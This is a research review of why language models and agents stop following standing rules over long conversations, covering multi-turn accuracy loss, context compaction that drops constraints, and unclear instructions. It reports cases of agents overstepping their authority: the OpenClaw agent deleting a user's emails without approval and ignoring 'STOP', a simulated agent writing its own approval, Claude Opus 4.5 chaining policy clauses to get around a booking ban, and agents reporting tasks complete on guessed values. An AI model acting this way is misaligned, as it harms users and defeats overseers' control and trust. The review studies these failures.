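Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in aptitude and unreliability. Suppose both average 60 over ten tasks. The first solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of the tasks, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

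The average score was 39% lower in the Sharded condition than in Full. Concat scores were 95.1% of Full scores, so splitting up the instruction had lost little information. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, which means the models could still do most of the tasks, but much less predictably. For the same instruction, a model's best and worst conversations were about 50 points apart, and lowering the temperature did little to help.

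Early answers seem to be part of the reason. On the code and math tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Differences between the instructions, rather than the timing, could explain some of that gap. But the models also seemed to add to old attempts instead of rewriting them, since even correct programs were 27% longer in Sharded conversations than in Full ones. Translation, where each new sentence left the earlier ones unchanged, showed no real drop. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

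Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information. In Snowball, every message restated all the shards so far. In Recap, the conversation ran as in Sharded, then ended with a message restating everything. They tested both on two models and four of the tasks.

| Condition | What the user's messages contain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
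| Concat | All shards, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One new shard per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | One new shard plus all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | As Sharded, then all shards in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss. In both Recap and Concat, the last message contains every shard. The main difference is that in Recap the model also sees the earlier conversation, including its own replies. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Recap than in Concat, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, even though Recap gave them an extra attempt. This is probably the clearest evidence that earlier turns themselves hurt performance, although it concerns tasks rather than standing rules.

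### What newer models do

Studies from 2026 found that the problem persists, but its size varies a lot with the model and the test. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user adds a detail, corrects one, or moves on to a related task. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school math problems when it got each in a single message, but 80.5% after six changes, two of each kind. Changing tasks caused most of the drop. The model solved 96.0% after two added details alone, 97.0% after two corrections alone, and 87.5% after two changes of task alone.

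On software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0%. But agents like it tended to use up their allowed tool calls, mostly on searching the code, so its score doesn't mean that it had lost track of what the user wanted.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported larger losses in accuracy. They adapted 414 of the tasks Laban and colleagues had used and tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. Accuracy fell to 51.0% when they added two questions that clarified a requirement without changing it.

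They also had the user suggest a change and then reject it, which reduced accuracy to 47.4%. The shop's assistant could face something similar if a manager joined the chat, suggested raising the limit to $150, and then decided against it. The limit would still be $100, but "$150" would now be in the context. In about 60% of the cases where a model solved a task without the suggestion but failed with it, the wrong answer contained the rejected content. In a longer test on four models, four rejected suggestions reduced accuracy by about 21 points, compared with 8 for four rounds of clarification. This is good evidence that text can influence a model after the user has withdrawn it. The effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier turns, because accuracy still fell to 84.2% when the task, the suggestion and the rejection were all in a single message.

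The two studies are hard to reconcile on math, where both took their problems from the same benchmark. GPT 5.5 scored three points lower when Tack and colleagues added details, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18 points lower when the other study split up the problem. Tack and colleagues added details only twice per conversation, and the other study split each problem into more, smaller pieces. Perhaps newer models can handle a few added details but not many. For the older GPT-4o, Laban and colleagues had found that splitting a task over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

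Some of the loss may also come from the tests. On Chen and colleagues' database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% when the task came in pieces. Models that differ so much in capability seem unlikely to lose track of a conversation to the same degree, so something about those tasks may limit the score. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped only from 96% to 93%.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied models that answer questions using a search system. In 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, revealing the question a little at a time lowered answer quality by 11.7% and raised unreliability by 47%. Part of this happened because the search system found worse documents when the wording of the question changed. But even when it found every document the models needed, they scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, on a 100-point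 scale, because they made worse use of the evidence in view.

Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average in that study, though its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run. A closely related model, Gemma 4 26B, fell from an average of about 95% to 57% over the four types of task in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Long conversations evidently affect models differently, even within the same family.

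### Whether the model misreads the user

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that scores fall but dispute the reason. They argue that models get lost because they misread users who express themselves in fragments. A model trained to be helpful will reasonably guess what a typical user means, and the simulated users in the earlier tests never correct a wrong guess, though a real customer probably would.

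They write the probability of a response R in context C as a sum over the possible intentions I of the user:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The paper distinguishes a model's ability to carry out a known request from its ability to work out the request from the conversation, and claims that the second ability is what fails. It tests this by putting another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, guided by rules drawn from earlier failures. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with full instructions and 48.5% with instructions in pieces, and the mediator raised the lower score to 72.6%. (The paper gives the full-instruction average as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) Adding a summary or a memory system to GPT-4o-mini helped far less than the mediator did, which suggests that recalling facts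 was not the main difficulty.

However, the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies from its view. The assistant would also be expected to improve if those replies were causing the problem. The formula doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes what the two sides disagree about, which is whether the rest of the context still affects the response once the intention is known.

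The comparison between Recap and Concat tests that assumption fairly directly. In both conditions, the user has stated the whole task by the last message, but the models did worse when the earlier turns were present. Tack and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT 5.5 with database questions. When they restated the user's full current request at every turn, the model's accuracy after a change of task rose from 65% to 75%, but it reached 80% when the model got the same question in a single message.

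The Concat result also undermines a stronger claim by Liu and colleagues, that larger or better-trained models can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the information they would need. The shards alone were enough for about 95% of the original score. But their diagnosis looks partly right for conversations that switch between tasks. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two changes of task. Both misreading what the user wants and interference from the history seem to contribute.

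### Prohibitions and requirements in the same conversation

The studies so far mostly measure whether a model completes a task. Gamage tested standing rules in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helped debug a web application and, at turn 2, read a policy file with eight rules about format. Three rules required the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with "[AUDIT-OK]", and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

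After some specific requests, the user repeatedly told the model to continue its investigation. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. The text never grew much longer than 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the rules remained in view. Some trials included descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3, a model from the French company Mistral AI, followed three of the rules.

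| Turn | Incident number | No code blocks | No bullet points | No bullet points, with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 73% | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 53% | 20% | 20% |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared in every report. A misread request can't explain the drop, because the rule was explicit and the final request was the same at every depth. But without the extra tools, Mistral's compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87%.

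Requirements may last longer than prohibitions because following them reinforces them. Every response with the incident number adds another example to the context, and after a dozen turns the model could continue the pattern even if the policy file no longer had any influence. A response without bullet points is a much weaker example because nothing in it indicates that bullet points are forbidden. But a single slip adds a clear example of a bulleted list.

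Gamage considers this explanation but favors attention as the main cause of the decline. Gamage argues that if requirements sustained themselves, models would follow them consistently from turn 5, and some models didn't. That argument isn't very convincing, because a pattern has to build up before it can sustain itself. With no extra tools, the share of reports in which NVIDIA's Nemotron included the incident number rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 included the "[AUDIT-OK]" tag less than half the time at every depth. This also fits the explanation, since each response without the tag is an example of leaving it out.

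The last column of the table is also a problem for the attention account, at least in its simplest form. Apart from turn 5, adding 10,000 tokens made no clear difference to Mistral's use of bullet points. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so a gap of ten points is only three trials. Gamage ran a separate control with meaningless filler of similar length on two other models. The filler accounted for 38% of the harm that the tool descriptions did to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the added text seems to have mattered more than its length. Across all the data, the number of tokens did predict failure better than the number of turns, but many of the longer contexts also contained the tool descriptions.

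A better test would replace the model's earlier responses with ones that follow every rule and then ask for the report at turn 25. If compliance recovered, the model's own earlier violations caused the drop. If it stayed low, length or distraction would be the better explanation. Gamage proposes this experiment but did not run it.

The results also cover a narrow range of rules and models. All eight rules concern format, and nobody has shown that compliance with a ban on large refunds falls at the same rate as compliance with a ban on bullet points. The model read the rules from a file it opened with a tool, which may carry less weight than a system prompt. Only four models have separate figures for each rule, and Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point ban rose and fell without a steady decline. Gemma 4 31B, which had lost little in the tests with search systems, broke a rule in just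 two of its 363 trials. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its overall record could not get worse. The trials date from March and April 2026 and did not include the newest models.

If the shop also required an order number in every reply, a reply with an order number would not show that the assistant was still following the refund limit.

Starting a new chat would remove the lenient precedent. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and to take the result to a new conversation. This removes the model's old mistakes, but a standing rule carries over only if the consolidated text includes it.

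## The view that the rule was lost when the conversation was shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant running on Yue's Mac mini. According to posts by Yue that Willison (2026) reproduces, the request ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

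Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but that the real one was so big it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. During compaction, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue also called the episode a "rookie mistake".

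The posts and a screenshot are good evidence of what the agent did. They show the instruction, the deletion commands, and four messages that Yue sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last of which was "STOP OPENCLAW". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports hundreds of deleted emails.

The cause is less certain. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, reports only that Yue "believes" compaction was responsible. Without the summary the harness wrote, outsiders can't check whether the rule was missing from it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts at Yue's request, so it might have applied that permission to the new inbox. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept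 going after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them on in time, or the model read them and kept going anyway.

### How compaction works

The harness keeps count of the tokens in the conversation. If H is the history, ℓ(H) its length and L the size of the context window, compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where α is a fraction that the harness's developers choose. It is usually 0.90 to 0.95, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α at 0.9, the harness would compact the conversation at 115,200 tokens.

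The harness then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt to summarize it. *Lost in Context Compaction* reproduces two of the prompts in use. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include anything that helps the model continue the task, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The prompt doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a fixed template with a heading for "Constraints & Preferences". If compaction did remove Yue's instruction, it did so even though the template had a place for it.

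Finally, the harness discards the old history and continues from the summary, sometimes keeping the most recent messages too. In the tests for *Lost in Context Compaction*, conversations of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token conversations were only slightly shorter, so a rule from a long conversation shares about the same space with far more material.

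Many harnesses keep the system prompt unchanged when they shorten a conversation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave three models the same rules in different places and then compacted the conversation. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. The shop's refund rule would probably survive, because it is in the system prompt. But a rule that a manager typed into the chat, such as "no refunds on clearance items today", would not have that protection.

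Prohibitions are easy to leave out of a summary because they aren't part of the progress it describes. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a plan for returning a failed software deployment to an earlier version. The operator tells it not to carry out the plan and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check fails. The summary records this and adds that "a direct rollback target is available", but it omits the instruction to wait. Everything in the summary is true and useful for the task, but an agent that reads nothing else has no reason to wait.

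### A test with a simulated inbox

*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and OpenClaw's summarizing prompt. The simulated inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens. The user asked for suggestions, told the agent not to act without approval, and never gave any. The delete tool worked without any further check.

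The agent went through the inbox 20 times up to the point of compaction. The researchers continued each run five times, with different wordings of "keep going", which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of them, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30. Only 20 separate runs cover the period before compaction, so they don't rule out a modest risk of deletion in that period. If the true rate were 14% per run, 20 runs without a deletion would happen about one time in twenty.

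The summary had kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The overall violation rate depends both on how often the rule is lost and on what the agent does in each case:

P(violation) = P(lost) × P(violation | lost) + P(kept) × P(violation | kept)

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept, so the overall deletion rate is 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.30. Even without the rule, the agent deleted no emails in most sessions, possibly because some summaries still described the task as suggesting deletions. In at least one session, the summary instead described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which is worse than omitting the rule because it gives the agent a false instruction to follow.

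### Whether losing the rule causes the violation

Chen tested seven models on nine tasks. The agent first received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or on purchases above $100. It then did other work, and finally got a request that it could only fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the resulting tool call. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, which shortens the history, the average violation rate rose to 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never received the rule, the rate was 47%.

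Chen then sorted the compacted conversations by whether the summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when it did and 38% when it didn't. These figures combine ordinary compaction with two conditions in which an attacker had tampered with the conversation, so the 38% doesn't measure ordinary use alone.

An experiment on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that losing the rule causes the model to break it. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Chen concludes that length was not the cause, but 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's session.

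GLM-5.1 had seemed to follow rules better than the other six models. To find out why, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows violation rates for rules specific to one organization, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
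| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. Its low rate came mostly from writing summaries that kept the rule. The acting model also mattered, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was acting. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

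Ying and colleagues at Tencent controlled what the summary contained. They simulated workplace tasks in which a forbidden action became available partway through, but a permitted way to proceed remained. In four kinds of task, five models followed the rules in all 100 runs with the full history and in all 100 runs with a summary that included the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, the models broke them in 87% of runs. This is strong evidence that shortening a conversation does not itself cause models to break rules, as long as the summary includes them.

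The 87% figure doesn't measure how often real summaries lose a rule, because the researchers removed the rules on purpose. They also picked the four kinds of task because violations were common in them. Across all ten kinds in the main experiment, the violation rate without the rules was 62%, ranging from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a deployment. With the rules in place, it was again 0%.

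How an agent behaves without a rule also depends on its training. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for five rules that an organization might invent, such as writing only in English or keeping purchases under $100. It raised them by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow these norms without being told to, so removing the rule makes little difference, but their training doesn't cover a particular organization's $100 limit. A safety test that covers only the general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

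### Why estimates of survival differ

*Lost in Context Compaction* gives the lowest estimate of how many rules survive, an average of 17%. The researchers wrote 15 rules, inserted them one at a time at the start of a long conversation, and had another model judge whether the summary still contained the rule. Survival varied widely between methods, as these results for some of them show.

| Summarizer and prompt | Agent sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
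|---|---|---|---|
| No summary, last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% average includes two methods that don't write a summary and kept almost no rules. Without them, the average is about 23%, and GPT-5.4-mini alone averages about 50%, even though its conversations were more than twice as long. The chats were an especially hard test because the researchers had joined about 128 separate conversations into one, so the rule came from the first of many loosely related exchanges. Although the rule began with "For the rest of this session", a summarizer could easily treat it as no longer relevant.

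Salle and colleagues found that constraints survived compaction much more often in real use. They studied 44 Claude Code sessions in which the harness had compacted the conversation at least once. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge from another model family.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a rule. More than a third of the 269 constraints described a feature the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6% of those, since they are the task itself. *Lost in Context Compaction* excludes the task from its definition of a rule. Without the feature requests, summaries lost about 26% of the constraints in the real sessions. They lost about 36% of the instructions about how to work and the limits on what the agent could touch, which are the closest equivalents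 to Yue's instruction.

The choice of summarizer probably matters more. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. All the agents had the same summarizing prompt, which asked them to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 83% of the rules per summary, GPT-5.4 about 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex about 9%. Using realistic rules doesn't guarantee a high rate either. *Lost in Context Compaction* used 126 constraints from real software issues, and none of its summarizers, which this time did not include GPT-5.4-mini, kept more than 28.6%.

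Rules also survived more often when they came later in the session or when the session was shorter. With gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of rules in the agent sessions survived when they were in the first user message, 57% when they were in the middle, and 80% when they were in the last message before compaction. In agent sessions of 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. Real users state rules throughout a session, so many of their rules come shortly before compaction.

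Most of these figures are for a single compaction. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth was missing 1.9, and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each new summary partly from the previous one, so a lost rule stays lost unless the user repeats it. A figure like 81% is therefore of little use for predicting how an agent will behave when it runs for days.

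### Keeping the rule out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summarizer to preserve every rule. Adding this request to Anthropic's prompt raised the rate at which rules survived in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. Calling the rule important and repeating it also help, but only up to a point.

A more effective approach is to store the rules separately. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes an extractor, a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, the extractor adds the instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The extractor listed between 90% and 95% of the rules. When models had to choose between an answer that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, they chose the obedient answer 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54%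 after ordinary compaction.

The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails without approval, catching 88% of them. Losing these rules can do the most damage. The extractor also reads only what the user types, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a file.

Chen's version, called pinning, has the harness store the exact wording of the rule and reinsert it after every compaction. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and outside of attacks it brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history. Pinning needs exact wording to store, so it can't protect an understanding that the user never put into words. The pinned rule is also still only text that the model can disregard, unlike a check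 in the refund tool.

### Violations with the rule in place

In the inbox experiment, putting the rule back was less effective. The researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

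The result may differ from Chen's 0% because this test allowed more turns. Chen's agents made one decision soon after the summary, while the inbox agent could continue for hundreds of turns and break the rule on any of them. Some summaries may also have described the task as deleting emails, which could have weakened the effect of repeating the rule.

Repeating a rule is also an imperfect test of whether its loss caused the violations, because a rule at the end of the text works better than the same rule far back. The team behind *Lost in Context Compaction* let gpt-oss use tools freely on requests covered by six of the 15 rules. Leaving out responses that the judge couldn't classify, these were the rates of compliance:

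| What the model could read | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect. Even with nothing removed, the model ignored the rule about a quarter of the time, which fits the view that a rule can weaken while it is still in the context. The last row therefore reflects the benefit of a fresh reminder as well as the benefit of restoring the lost rule.

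Models also break rules in conversations too short for compaction. In an earlier experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents that could take a forbidden action did so in 9.3% of 300 runs with the rules fully in view. In the program-rebuilding task, 12 of the Opus 4.6 runs on the two main programs broke a rule, 10 of them before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The two GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the timing is little evidence that losing the rules caused the violations.

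Salle and colleagues tested whether agents break a rule more often after a summary drops it than after a summary keeps it. On the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the intervals after a summary that had dropped it and in 0.3% of those after a summary that had kept it. In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences are small enough to be chance. The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, where agents broke 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 kept ones, but those are very few cases.

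In the real sessions, agents violated 33 of the 161 constraints that came up again (20.5%), and the summary had kept the constraint in 26 of those 33 cases. If the difference in these sessions is genuine and compaction caused it, keeping every constraint in every summary would have lowered the violation rate to about 19%. Some of the violations were probably failures to build a feature correctly rather than disobedience, and better summaries wouldn't have prevented those. There would be more room for improvement with summaries that lose more rules, like GPT-5.3-Codex's.

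## The view that the instruction was unclear

Suppose the refund rule, "Never approve a refund above $100 without a manager's approval", is still in the system prompt word for word, and nothing earlier in the chat has weakened it. The customer with the broken lamp agrees to take $140 in store credit, and the assistant issues it without asking a manager. The shop's owner considers this a violation, but plenty of people wouldn't call store credit a refund. On this view, in many apparent violations the model read its instruction in a reasonable way, but the person who wrote it meant something else.

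The best argument for this view is that the model has only the text of the instruction. A new employee given the same sentence would also see how colleagues handle store credit, remember what happened last month, and know whom to ask. People who write rules usually notice a gap after something has gone wrong, when the meaning they intended seems obvious.

### What an instruction can leave open

The word "refund" has two readings, and the assistant could act on either. Other instructions use plain words but don't specify which cases they cover or how long they last. For example, a manager types, "You can approve the lamp refunds", meaning those for the two customers who are waiting, and the assistant approves every lamp refund for the rest of the day.

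Rules also lack exceptions their authors would have wanted. If the manufacturer recalls the lamp because it can catch fire, and the shop has promised all buyers their money back, the refund rule still requires a manager to approve each payment. An assistant that pays immediately breaks the rule but does what the owner wants.

Two rules can each be clear and still conflict. For example, the shop might also tell the assistant to settle every complaint within the first chat. When no manager is on duty, the assistant can't follow both that rule and the refund rule. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions from different sources, but both of these come from the shop.

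Most instructions also don't cover what to do when the permitted option is unavailable. If the manager doesn't answer for an hour, the assistant could wait, turn the customer away, pay $100 now and leave the rest for later, or approve two refunds of $70. Approving two refunds arguably follows the wording of the rule, although the owner would not be happy with it.

### Asking or assuming

When an instruction leaves something open, the model can ask, or it can pick a reading and carry on. Let p be the chance that its reading is the intended one, D the damage if it isn't, and K the cost of interrupting someone. Asking is the better choice when

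(1 − p) × D > K

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the rule doesn't cover store credit, a wrong guess would cost the shop $140, and asking the manager would cost $1 of their time. Guessing would cost $14 on average, so the assistant should ask. For a $5 voucher, guessing would cost 50 cents on average, so asking isn't worth the $1.

Training may teach a different calculation. Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the more helpful of two replies. A finished answer tends to look more helpful than a question, and the judge may never learn that the answer rested on a wrong guess. Automatic scoring has the same effect if it gives no credit for asking, however large D is, like the pass/fail benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized. This could plausibly explain why models trained to be helpful would assume too much, but it too still needs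 a direct test.

How often agents ask is easier to measure. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) simulated 35 online services, such as Gmail and Slack, and gave twelve models tasks that involved several services. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needed information only the user had. For example, a user wants to move tonight's family dinner, but her preferred time isn't in any email or calendar. The prompt told agents to search the apps and ask for whatever they couldn't find, and a simulated user answered direct questions.

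In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. Only 4.7% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. These figures don't measure how often agents guess in ordinary use, because annotators designed the tasks around missing information and kept only tasks that a reference model had failed without help.

GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%, so training a model to be helpful doesn't have to make it guess. The harness can also matter. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user when it ran in a simple harness, but in OpenClaw it made more than 150 tool calls looking for information that only the user had.

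A model that contacts the user may still not ask for the information it needs. Yang and colleagues reviewed 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5 and found that it asked for the missing information in 22. In some of the other eight, it had guessed a value and reported that the task was complete.

### A permitted route around the rule

The best-known example of a gap in a rule comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The model played a customer service agent for an airline whose policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the correct answer in the test was to refuse such requests. Instead, the model found two ways to help. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, which it treated as different from a change. The other relied on the policy allowing passengers to move to a higher cabin and allowing flight changes on every other kind of ticket, so the model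 could upgrade the passenger first and then change the flight.

The test counted both as failures. Anthropic thought the model acted out of something like empathy for customers in difficult circumstances. The behavior disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not only a direct one.

As the view predicts, the violation went away when the wording changed, though the model and the task stayed the same. But the original wording seems to have left a loophole the model could use, rather than misled it. Anthropic described the behavior as conflicting with the apparent intent of the policy, and a model that can combine two clauses to get around a ban can probably work out that the airline would object. An assistant that approves two refunds of $70 may likewise know why the shop has a limit.

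Whether the airline's agent broke a rule depends on whether the rule is its wording or its purpose. The agent did not violate the wording, and human agents sometimes do the same for a customer they feel sorry for. When the company announced the model, it described the behavior as creative problem solving but conceded that in other settings, finding a clever way around an intended limit could count as gaming the rules. The new wording stated the rule's purpose, which is a useful example for people who write rules, because a list of forbidden routes would have covered only the ones somebody had already thought of.

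### Who decides that a rule was broken

If instructions are often unclear, people should disagree about whether a model has followed them. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) tested this on a small scale, using 65 custom instructions from Reddit posts. Custom instructions are standing preferences that a user saves for every chat. For each instruction, GPT-5 Mini acted as an auditor, chatting with GPT-5 Chat and flagging replies that seemed to break the instruction. It flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions.

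Two experts independently judged the flagged conversations. One considered 39% of them to be violations and the other 31%. Both saw a violation in 22.2%, and at least one did in 48.1%.

The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by luck. Judges who find violations 39% and 31% of the time would agree by luck on about 54% of conversations. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck. Clark and colleagues report 0.383, which they call fair. (They also put the raw agreement at 61%, but their other figures imply about 74%, since the experts agreed wherever both or neither saw a violation.)

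So the same conversations give a violation rate of 22.2% or 48.1%, depending on whether one expert's opinion is enough to count a violation. When a study relies on a single judge, whether a person or a model, readers can't tell how much the reported rate depends on that judge. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the same judge scores every model and doesn't favor one.

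Some of the flagged conversations are difficult to judge. One user had set a preference for concise answers, and the auditor then asked for three paragraphs. GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs, which could be seen as either ignoring a standing preference or following a more specific request. The instruction doesn't specify which takes priority. In other conversations the auditor pushed for a violation, for instance by asking for American spellings when the model had been instructed to use Australian ones. Clark and colleagues don't think such cases reflect anything real users worry about.

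People should agree more often about precise rules, such as a $100 limit, than about preferences of style. In MultiVerse, where the instructions came with written criteria for what counted as following them, human reviewers confirmed the automatic judge's decision in every instruction check they audited. But the reviewers could see the judge's verdict and explanation, which makes agreement easier.

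Agents broke those more precise instructions too. Two of the benchmark's settings added instructions about how to do the work, such as checking something before acting or using a certain format for the final answer. In 30.6% of the failed attempts in these settings, the agent met every requirement for the outcome but broke one of these instructions. Agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask and when to proceed, and procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. Annotators picked instructions that made a reference model fail, so these results are weak evidence about everyday use.

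Every model received the same instructions, so wording alone can't explain why GPT-6 Astra violated 1.1% of the criteria about when to ask and when to proceed, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories of instruction. A defender of the view could answer that clarity depends on the reader, and that a better model needs less explanation. That's fair, but then "the instruction was unclear" and "the model was bad at reading instructions" can describe the same violation, and the choice between them depends on whether it's easier to change the text or the model.

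### Acting beyond what the user authorized

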